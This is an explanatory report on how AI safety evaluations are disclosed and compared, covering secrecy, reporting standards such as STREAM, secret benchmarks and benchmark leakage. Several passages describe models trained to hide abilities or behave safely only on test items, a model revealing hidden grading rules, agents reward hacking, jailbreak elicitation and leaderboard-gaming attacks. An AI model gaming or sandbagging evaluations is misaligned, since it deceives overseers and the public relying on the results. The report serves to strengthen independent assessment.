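# Confidential but verifiable AI assurance reports: disclosure, secrecy and comparability

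## What an assurance report has to do, and what developers and testers keep secret

An AI assurance report sets out claims about an AI system, the criteria and evidence used to check them, and the conclusion, for people who cannot examine the system themselves. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats assurance as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy AI systems are, and counts more than 524 companies in the British market for it. Much of the evidence behind such reports is secret, and some of it has to be. Readers must therefore decide how far to trust a conclusion without seeing much of the evidence for it, and whether it means the same as a similar-sounding conclusion about a rival system.

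### The parts of a report and its readers

Accountants already write assurance reports on subjects other than company accounts, such as a firm's environmental programmes. The international standard for this work, published in Malaysia as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), sets out a structure that AI assurance reports could also use. Every engagement has at least three parties: the one responsible for the subject being examined, the practitioner who examines it, and the intended users of the result. The practitioner measures the subject against criteria, gathers evidence and states a conclusion in writing.

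For an AI system, the responsible party is normally the developer, which builds the system and holds its secrets. The examiner may be an outside party that tests the system itself (an evaluator) or one that reads the developer's confidential evidence and judges the developer's conclusions (a reviewer). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that an AI report should state its scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the auditor's reservations, and how much assurance the work supports.

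Different readers want different things from an assurance report. A hospital or bank buying an AI system wants to avoid repeating an expensive investigation that somebody competent has already done. Insurers need risk data to price a policy, and Brundage and colleagues note that some, lacking this data, have excluded AI-related harms altogether. Regulators and the public want to know whether a system is safe enough to be sold. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that developers increasingly use outside test results to persuade governments and other stakeholders that a model is ready for release.

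### What it takes to believe 985 out of 1,000

In an invented but typical example, a developer states that its model refused 985 of 1,000 dangerous chemistry requests. The criteria define what counts as a dangerous request and what counts as a refusal. The evidence is the requests, the model's replies and the grades. The conclusion might be that the model's safeguards are good enough for public release. That does not follow from the score alone, because the other 15 replies might be useless, or one of them might give a working route to a nerve agent.

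The number is less certain than it looks. Even if the requests were a random sample of everything that people with bad intentions might ask, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 0.9% to 2.5%. The requests are almost certainly not a random sample, because somebody wrote them, and a determined attacker would rephrase and try again. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attack safeguards hard rather than rely on mild tests.

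A careful reader would want to know at least the following.

| What the reader needs to know | Can anyone publish it? |
|---|---|
| The tested model is the one on sale | A version label, yes. Proof that the label is accurate is harder |
| The requests were dangerous, varied and cleverly put | Only in outline. The full list could help attackers, and developers could train on it |
| How the graders recognised a refusal | The rule, yes. The graded replies, mostly not |
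| What the 15 other replies contained | Not if any of them would work |
| The model had not seen the requests in training | Only as a bare statement. Checking it means opening the training data |
| How many times the developer ran the test | Yes, and a count gives away very little |

Some of this can be disclosed with almost no loss of secrecy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that an arbitrary identifier can mark a model version without revealing anything about the model. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer's screen, ties each evaluation on its hidden questions to fixed versions of the dataset, code, prompts and grading model. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, used to compare models.) A developer could print the same kinds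 of labels beside the 985 without revealing any of the requests.

Whether to disclose the requests themselves is a harder question. The accounting standard requires that readers have access to the criteria, so that they can understand how the practitioner measured the subject, but it lets the evidence stay in the practitioner's files. In an AI test, criteria and evidence overlap. The 1,000 requests are evidence, but they are also the only full statement of what "dangerous chemistry request" means in this claim, so keeping them secret hides part of the criteria.

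### What developers withhold

Developers guard a model's weights most closely. These are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who copies them has the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that developers protect the weights because they represent a huge investment, are intellectual property, and may have military or criminal uses. To their knowledge, no external evaluator has ever received a readable copy of a leading model's weights so that a benchmark could be kept secret.

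Outsiders usually get API access, sending requests over the internet and receiving replies while the model stays on the developer's computers. With access to model internals, an evaluator can also inspect the weights or the intermediate calculations behind a reply. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a scale from black-box access (inputs and outputs only) through grey-box access (some internals) to white-box access (all internals). It also describes an intermediate arrangement in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it.

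Training methods and architecture (the model's internal layout) are commercially valuable because they save computing power. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic advances halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A competitor who learns such a method gets the same saving without having to develop it. Even small disclosures can therefore look risky. Evaluators would like to see the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, because these reduce random variation in test results, but researchers have shown that they can also be used to infer an undisclosed dimension of the model's architecture.

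Sharing training data with outsiders raises legal as well as commercial problems. The data may include what people wrote or uploaded on the developer's other services, and disclosing that can breach data protection law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The data can also contain sensitive or illegal material that would cause harm if it leaked.

Developers also keep some facts secret because publishing them would be dangerous. A detailed account of how a safeguard works, for example, helps people get around it. Developers already withhold details of how they think someone could use a model to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and Brundage and colleagues expect them to withhold more as criminals and states misuse AI systems. The developer Anthropic gives much the same two reasons for its own secrecy. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the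 company cannot publish all its safety information because some would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive.

### Secrets that happen to flatter

These are good reasons, but a developer that wants to bury a bad result can also call it commercially sensitive, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether it is. Bucknall and colleagues include some unflattering motives in their list of secrets. Being secretive about training data can shield a developer from copyright claims, and being vague about model versions lets a developer submit a cautious model for testing and sell one that complies with more requests. The UK government gives more ordinary reasons why firms turn down requests from assurance providers: they put shipping products first, they do not realise how risky their systems are, or they fear oversharing because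 nobody has told them what information the provider needs.

Selective publication can mislead without a single false statement. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading lab tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the one that scored best. Suppose a developer making the chemistry claim tested 27 variants that would each refuse 97.5% of such requests in the long run. Their scores would vary by chance, and the best would typically be around 985 out of 1,000. The developer could truthfully report that score while selling a model that fails 25 times in 1,000. The report would leave out the number of variants tried, which is not a real trade secret.

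A less clear-cut case arose in 2026 over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and had read the confidential version of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public statement was defensible, but it omitted the company's doubt. Readers deciding how worried to be would have wanted to know about that doubt, and it is hard to see how disclosing it would have helped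 a competitor or a criminal.

Under the standard that the Malaysian Institute of Accountants adopted, an omission can count as a misstatement, just as a wrong figure can. A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law allows. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to go further and draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That seems the right default for the count of test runs, where disclosure does so little harm. It would be unfair to apply it to the text of the 15 failed replies, which even an honest developer should not publish.

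### The mutual privacy problem

Evaluators also keep secrets, chiefly their test questions. Some questions are dangerous to publish. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, observes that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself have to contain such knowledge. Evaluators also have reason to keep harmless questions secret, because a developer that knows them can prepare the model for the test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer might train a model to hide its true abilities on particular test tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks. In the chemistry example, the model would refuse the 1,000 requests it had practised on but might answer a new one.

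Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars used steering position, speed and other readings to detect the official test, and ran the emission controls properly only during it. Volkswagen's engineers could build that software because they knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would not need such elaborate software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

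Test questions can end up in a developer's next round of training data even if nobody intends to cheat, because questions sent through an API reach the developer's computers in readable form. Trask and colleagues cite one study that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Developers can promise to keep no logs, but the evaluator can't verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, responded to this risk by running OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and keeping their fully private set away from the company's API.

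So each side holds something that the other side's work seems to require. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Let P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> be the same things with the roles reversed. If P<sub>M</sub> and R<sub>E</sub> have any member in common, or P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> do, there is a privacy problem. The problem is mutual when both overlaps exist:

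P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

For the chemistry claim, the overlap between P<sub>M</sub> and R<sub>E</sub> includes the training data and a version of the model without safeguards. An evaluator would like to search the data for the test requests, and to try the model without safeguards to learn what it would answer if it didn't refuse. The developer has reasons to withhold both.

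The other overlap concerns the evaluator's 1,000 requests, which the developer has no real need to read. The developer needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and protecting confidential material. The obvious way to get it is to watch the evaluator, which exposes the requests. Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as a kind of information, which makes the problem look more tractable than the formula suggests. If the developer could get its assurance without watching, the conflict on that side would disappear. Trask and colleagues have piloted one possible method, a sealed computing environment called a secure enclave, on a Google model.

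One could argue that evaluators should not keep their tests secret, because the public needs to see a test to judge whether it is any good. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, but suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators instead, and that evaluators could be more open about tests in less sensitive fields. A second objection is that secrecy makes tests worse. After METR, then called ARC, had audited one of its models, Anthropic remarked that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour had it known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can offer deeper access and more information about the model without seeing the test. Evaluators would then waste some effort rediscovering what the developer already knows, but Bucknall and colleagues think independence may be worth it.

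In practice, developers have more bargaining power than evaluators. Bucknall et al. described a system of voluntary agreements in which a developer that disliked an evaluator's terms could walk away without consequence. As a result, the developer's secrets were strictly protected, while the evaluator had only a promise that its own would be kept. They also warned that a badly drafted legal requirement could reverse this imbalance and put the model's security at risk.

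### Confidentiality, verifiability and comparability

Three properties of an assurance report matter here. Confidentiality is the degree to which it keeps protected information from people who should not have it. Verifiability is the degree to which a reader can check a claim without relying on the word of the party making it. Comparability is the degree to which the same statement in two reports means the same thing.

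If the chemistry developer publishes all 1,000 requests with the model's replies, anyone with API access can repeat the test, which makes the result much easier to verify. Other developers can also run the same list and compare their scores. But the test is no longer confidential, and people who want replies that work can get any that the model gave. The gain in comparability will probably not last, because the public list will end up in training data. A score of 985 for next year's model may then reflect familiarity with the questions rather than the caution behind this year's score.

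Now suppose an evaluator keeps the requests secret and protects them further by writing a new set for each model. A second developer's score of 970 then comes from a different thousand requests, which may be much harder. Using the same secret set for every model would make the scores comparable, but the evaluator would have to send that set through each developer's API, which could expose it. The depth of checking can also differ. If one developer gave access to its model's internals and the other allowed only API access, the two scores would not be equally well supported even if the requests were identical, so a reader who saw only 985 and 970 could easily pick the less safe model.

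## Standard report formats and the details that make results comparable

Two developers can run the same kind of test, report it honestly and still mislead anyone who compares their scores. Suppose developer A reports that its model refused 98.5% of 1,000 dangerous chemistry requests, and developer B reports 97% on a similar set of 1,000. A's testers made each request once, whereas B's made each one ten times and counted it as refused only if the model refused every time. A's higher score therefore doesn't show that its model is safer. Standard report formats exist largely to show readers such differences in method.

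### Converting between one attempt and ten

Let p be the chance that a single attempt gets a harmful answer. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A's p is 0.015, so over ten attempts its failure rate would be 1 − 0.985<sup>10</sup>, or about 14%. B's 3% is already a ten-attempt figure, so its failure rate per attempt is 1 − 0.97<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 0.3%.

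| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Headline refusal rate | 98.5% (one attempt) | 97% (ten attempts) |
| Failure rate per attempt | 1.5% | about 0.3% |
| Failure rate over ten attempts | about 14% | 3% |

The safer model, B, has the lower headline figure, and A's failure rate is nearly five times B's on either measure. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap this big. On the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-attempt failure rate is about 9% to 22% for A and about 2% to 4% for B.

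This result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose A's model would always answer the 15 requests that got through and never answer the other 985. A's failure rate would then stay at 1.5% after nine more attempts at each request, and its model would do better than B's. But testers who learn from each refusal and reword the request might push A's rate above 14%. A's actual rate is probably between these cases, because some requests are harder for a model to recognise as dangerous than others.

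Readers can't settle this from the two headline figures, but B could if its testers kept their results in order. It would only need to publish the share of requests that its model refused on the first attempt, which is directly comparable with A's 98.5% and would reveal almost nothing to attackers. A figure of about 99.7% would support the calculation. A figure of 97% would mean that all 30 failures came on the first try, and that A's model does better when an attacker tries only once.

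### Model cards, system cards and STREAM

Developers usually publish test results in a document that accompanies a new model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card* in 2019 as a format for a model's basic details, performance and risks. Many developers now publish *system cards*, which serve much the same purpose and often look like scientific papers. The format is loose, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their tests.

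*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter format for one kind of test. STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues drafted it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

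The first group requires a report to explain what danger the test relates to, what score would be worrying, and what a typical question looks like. The second covers the number of questions, the answer format and the grading. The third covers the model version, the safeguards in force and the elicitation, meaning the work testers do to bring out a behaviour, such as rewording requests or giving the model tools. The fourth covers scores and their uncertainty, and the fifth covers a comparison point, preferably the scores of human experts. The last group covers interpretation, including what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion and how much time its staff had to consider the results before release.

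Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller requirement, worth a whole point. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of test runs. For elicitation, the minimum includes how testers sampled the model's answers, such as whether they generated several and kept the best. Version 1 does not formally cover refusal tests like A's and B's, but the elicitation criterion would have shown the difference between them.

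Under STREAM, a developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that party's statement about it. Everything else must be in the report itself. For example, if a benchmark's designers published human scores in their own paper, the developer must copy those scores into its report so that readers don't have to look for them.

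STREAM grades how well a test is reported and leaves readers to judge the quality of the test itself. A developer could earn full marks for a badly flawed test as long as the report let an outsider see the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues offer the standard to developers as a template and to outsiders as a marking scheme. Its best-documented use so far is as a marking scheme, and three of the standard's creators did the marking.

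### The OECD's questionnaire and machine-readable records

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much broader scheme. Its reporting framework, launched in February 2025, lets organisations describe how they apply the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. According to CADE's summary, *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the original questionnaire covers risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests.

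Nineteen organisations submitted reports in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu among the participants. The OECD (2026) has since introduced a streamlined version to attract smaller firms, and it invites participants to update their reports every year.

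The OECD wants readers to compare organisations' risk management, and a buyer could use the responses to see whether a supplier has any process for finding risks. The responses would be little help in choosing between A and B, because they describe an organisation's practices rather than the conditions of a particular test. The OECD publishes them in full under the organisation's name, so a company can protect confidential details only by leaving them out or being vague. Taking part is voluntary and does not amount to certification.

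Other formats are designed to be read by software as well as people. MinBZK, the Dutch interior ministry, has proposed a standard written in YAML, a plain-text format in which each line typically pairs a field name with a value. It builds on the labels that developers attach to models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and adds fields for fairness measurements and formal system assessments. It also uses one card for each model and a separate system card for a group of models that do a job together. That distinction would matter if A's refusals came mostly from a second model that filters the first one's replies.

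If A's record contained "attempts: 1" and B's contained "attempts: 10", a website that ranks models could automatically flag the two scores as not comparable, but only if both developers used the same field name with the same definition. Reporting is still far from standardised. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist, and developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on benchmarks of responsible AI.

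### What developers actually disclose

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to mark the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM was published. They were among the most detailed at the time, so the results probably overstate the quality of reporting across the industry. Two analysts independently marked the reporting on most tests, and all three authors then settled the differences. They invited the companies to object.

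Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. A report that combined the best practice from all three would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them fully.

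None of the three reports met the other seven. They contained no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may worry about helping attackers, giving away commercial secrets or leaking questions into training data. These worries seem weakest as reasons for the last omission, since a developer could often say what would have changed its mind without revealing a question or a method.

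A test's answer format can hide differences between models. The Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to solve problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them on a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so this was hardly concealment. But a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

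The same problem affects a correction that Reed and colleagues made. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. However, the human scores for the virology test came from the harder version and Gemini's from the easier one, which makes the model look better than it should. Reed and colleagues disclose this in a caption.

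*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a wider survey of what companies disclose, from training data to customers. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each satisfactory disclosure. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 89.4% of the scores and discussed the rest. The average total was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The totals measure how much a company discloses, not whether its disclosures are true or its model is safe.

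On testing, companies were much readier to give results than the means of checking them.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 1 |
| Results on how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 0 |
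| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while bad risk results could help someone sue the company. A and B would already be in a minority because both published a safeguard result.

The Index's own scores are hard to compare between 2024 and 2025. The average fell 17 points, from 58 to 41, but most of the questions also changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were entirely new. The share of companies that agreed to submit their own reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. Some of the fall did reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The averages alone don't show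 how much of the fall came from such changes.

Six companies did not submit reports, so the team searched public documents for information about them, with help from an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information on 13 indicators per company that the people had missed, but it overlooked information they had found on 8 others. It also returned irrelevant material that only experts could filter out. Machine-readable reports would save researchers much of this work.

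### The minimum fields for a fair comparison

Even after A and B have both disclosed their attempts, comparing them can go wrong in other ways. A short list of fields in each report would reveal most of these problems.

**System version.** A developer may have tested one version and released another. STREAM requires developers to state whether they tested the version they released and, for full credit, to estimate the difference in capability if they did not.

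If one developer tests its model behind a filter that blocks dangerous replies and another tests its model without one, their scores measure different things. McCaslin and colleagues would ideally like developers to test both with and without safeguards. The first test shows what the safeguards achieve in normal use, and the second shows what an attacker could get after bypassing them.

**Attempts per request.** This is the difference that reversed the ranking above.

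The **effort spent on elicitation** affects how much a test result means. Sending the same request ten times is a much weaker test than having a specialist try ten different techniques. One of STREAM's sample answers, written for an imaginary developer, describes 47 jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training) as part of a toolkit that took 240 person-hours to develop. A 98.5% refusal rate would be much more impressive against that toolkit than against a few hours of attempts by an inexperienced tester.

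**Number of items.** A's and B's 1,000 requests give fairly narrow margins of error. The Claude 4 report included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. On a test that short, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

**Scoring rule.** B's 97% is a share of requests. If B had instead counted all 10,000 attempts separately and its model had refused 97% of them, its failure rate per attempt would be 3%, twice A's, and A's model would be safer. The rule should also specify who or what graded the responses. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably.

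A developer should report a confidence interval and the number of runs it is based on. If the developer makes ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests, it should calculate the interval from the 1,000 requests rather than the 10,000 attempts, because ten attempts at one request provide less information than one attempt at each of ten requests.

Most of this costs a developer little or nothing to publish.

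| Field | What publishing it reveals | What to publish if the detail is secret |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Nothing, if the label is arbitrary | – |
| Safeguards switched on | The types reveal little, but their workings help attackers | Types only: safety training, input filter, output filter |
| Attempts per request | Nothing useful | – |
| Effort spent on elicitation | The hours reveal little, but the methods can help attackers | A band of person-hours and broad types of method |
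| Number of items | Nothing useful | – |
| Scoring rule | The rule reveals little, but graded replies may be dangerous | The rule with a redacted example |
| Uncertainty | Nothing useful | – |

Ranges and categories already work elsewhere. The Transparency Index accepts figures rounded to one significant digit for the number of outsiders with special access to a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sorts evaluators' access time into bands, from no access before release to more than 20 business days. A developer could report elicitation the same way, using illustrative bands of under 40 person-hours, 40 to 400, and over 400. Somebody other than the developer should set the limits in advance and for everyone, or each developer will choose limits that make its own effort look best.

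A report can give effort as a band, because no formula corrects a score for person-hours, but it should give the exact number of attempts. Suppose A had reported its 1.5% failure rate as the result of "two to ten attempts" per request. The conversion above would then put its failure rate over ten attempts anywhere from 1.5% to about 7%, and readers couldn't tell whether its model was safer than B's, at 3%. The exact count reveals nothing useful to an attacker, so A has no good reason to withhold it.

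Even test questions can be partly public. STREAM's example of a redacted question blanks out the pathogen and about 600 words of laboratory steps in the sample answer, but shows the structure of the task and the question's difficulty percentile (54th). Readers can therefore tell that the test requires a detailed protocol rather than a few facts.

Companies sometimes overestimate what a general description would give away. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing other indicators. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at that level of detail does little or no harm to security. A general description is still an unverified claim unless someone checks it, which is why STREAM requires an independent party's statement for sensitive details that a developer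 leaves out.

### Box-ticking and going out of date

Fixed formats can encourage developers to fill in boxes without disclosing anything useful. Under the Index's earlier rules, for example, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". The 2025 edition requires the company to list the capabilities it specifically tried to improve in training.

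McCaslin and colleagues took the same approach with STREAM, replacing vague questions with specific ones. It is harder to give a vague answer about whether anyone independently checked the answer key than about how someone developed the test. Specific questions won't stop a developer from choosing an easy test, but they make that choice easier to spot. Brundage and colleagues, who also worry about audits becoming a checkbox exercise, want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming results on the ones the company picked.

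Results also go out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. A could state in its report that the 98.5% applies to one model version used with one version of its filter. If A replaced the filter, readers would know to stop relying on the figure until A had repeated the test.

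The fields will also need revising, as McCaslin and colleagues expect for STREAM. But revision makes results harder to compare across years, as happened when the Index improved its questions. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a small core of fields fixed for years and revise the rest. The seven fields above are good candidates for the core, since testers will need to count their attempts whatever the next generation of models can do.

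## Publishing scores from secret tests

Two reports can have all the same fields filled in and still not be comparable, because one developer's questions were harder than the other's. Putting the same questions to every model would fix this, but public questions soon lose their value. Some organisations therefore write a test, keep the questions secret, run every model on it under the same rules and publish only the results.

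Public test scores can be misleading when a model has already seen the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested this on ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, an openly available model from the Chinese company Baidu. Researchers gave the model a few questions from a public test and let it keep writing, and it produced other questions from the same test, complete with answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a typo in the original. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, the model's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. This correction is strict, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway, but the uncorrected ranking was unreliable.

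### AILuminate and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

AILuminate is a safety test run by MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks with companies and universities. It measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable replies in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to medical advice without a disclaimer. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues explain in *AILUMINATE* (2025) that three outside suppliers wrote most of the prompts. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category. It keeps the official set secret and lets developers practise on the other, a tenth of which is public.

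A group of AI models then grades each reply as violating the rules or not, and people check a small share of the grades. MLCommons also keeps the details of these grading models secret. A developer that knew these details could use the same models to filter its chatbot's replies, and would get a perfect score for a system that was not perfectly safe.

Readers see one of five grades, overall and for each hazard. Most of the grades depend on a reference system, which MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes as a composite of the two safest small models with openly available weights. The last column below assumes that the reference system violates the rules on 2% of prompts.

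| Grade | Rule | Violations, if the reference has 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Over 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 3% to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Under 1% |
| Excellent | Under 0.1%, whatever the reference | Under 0.1% |

The AILuminate family now includes tests in French and Chinese and tests of resistance to jailbreaking. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* gives the family's size as 59,624 prompts, 477 images and 109 models.

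Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, publishes percentages instead of grades in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It writes its own questions, keeps them private and runs new models on them. In early December 2026 the tracker held 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. For chemical and biological weapons, the score is the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt. For reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task, the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

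On the chemical test, where lower is better, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4%, its GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7%. All three figures are per-attempt rates, so readers don't have to convert them as they did with developers A and B. Readers still need to know how many attempts each figure is based on. If the attempts were independent, Gray Swan would need about 1,700 per model before a gap like the one between Astra and Sol was too large to attribute to chance.

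### How the questions get out

A test holder can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, so nobody else sees the questions. With a closed model, the questions go through the developer's API, so a single official run can expose the whole test. Running the test in a secure enclave would avoid this. Trask and colleagues piloted that method with AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed.

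Trask and colleagues also cite research showing that score inflation from leaked questions grows with the share of the test that has leaked and with the size of the model. This is awkward for test holders because many of the largest models are closed.

Grading rules can leak as well as questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an experiment on the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, using a task from Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents. The task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but did not specify vocal ranges. When researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program would check. Across 66 tasks, its answers included apparent hidden rules on 34, compared with 6 for the earlier Kimi K3. An AI judge counted these cases, so the totals may be somewhat off, but a model is unlikely to get four vocal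 ranges right by chance.

### What a score gives away

Even if no question leaked, the scores would carry information about the test. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An exact count on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, from 0 to 1,000, so it carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 1,001, or about 10 bits. A result with four grades carries at most 2 bits, and one of AILuminate's five grades carries at most 2.3. AILuminate's grades for 12 separate hazards could together carry up to 28 bits.

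The ten or so bits that one exact count can carry are harmless, but they add up if a developer can have its model scored repeatedly. A hundred exact counts could carry up to about 1,000 bits, enough to record the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to exploit the scores reported in machine learning competitions, where the organiser marks participants' answers against a hidden key. A cheat submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on every question. The vote combines their small advantages over chance into a bigger one. On 1,000 questions, 100 random submissions would typically raise the score from 50% to about 57%. The score would fall back to 50% on new questions, because the cheat has learned nothing about the subject.

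A safety test has no answer key of this kind, and few developers would submit random models. But a developer does something similar when it tries changes, checks the score after each one and keeps those that raise it. Some of the changes it keeps will have made the model safer, while others will only have improved its score on these particular questions.

Rounding the scores gives little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that their attack still works when the published scores are off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions that is about 3 percentage points, too coarse to distinguish a model that refuses 98.5% of dangerous requests from one that refuses 97%.

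### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's solution is to publish a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. They call this the Ladder mechanism. Let R<sub>t</sub> be the published failure rate after submission t, r<sub>t</sub> the failure rate that the organiser actually measured, and η the chosen margin. Then:

- if r<sub>t</sub> < R<sub>t−1</sub> − η, the organiser publishes r<sub>t</sub>, rounded to the nearest multiple of η;
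- otherwise it publishes R<sub>t−1</sub> again.

Suppose the margin is half a percentage point and a developer's first version fails on 3% of 1,000 requests. The organiser publishes 3%. A second version fails on 2.6%, which is too small an improvement, so the published figure stays at 3% and the developer can't tell whether its change helped. A third version fails on 1.5%, and the organiser publishes that. Starting from 3%, the published figure can change at most five times, however many versions the developer submits, so a developer trying to cheat learns very little from it.

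Blum and Hardt measure the mechanism's error as the largest gap, at any point, between the published figure and the true failure rate of the best version so far. After k submissions on n questions, and with a suitable margin, this error is very likely to be no more than a constant times

(log(kn) / n)<sup>1/3</sup>

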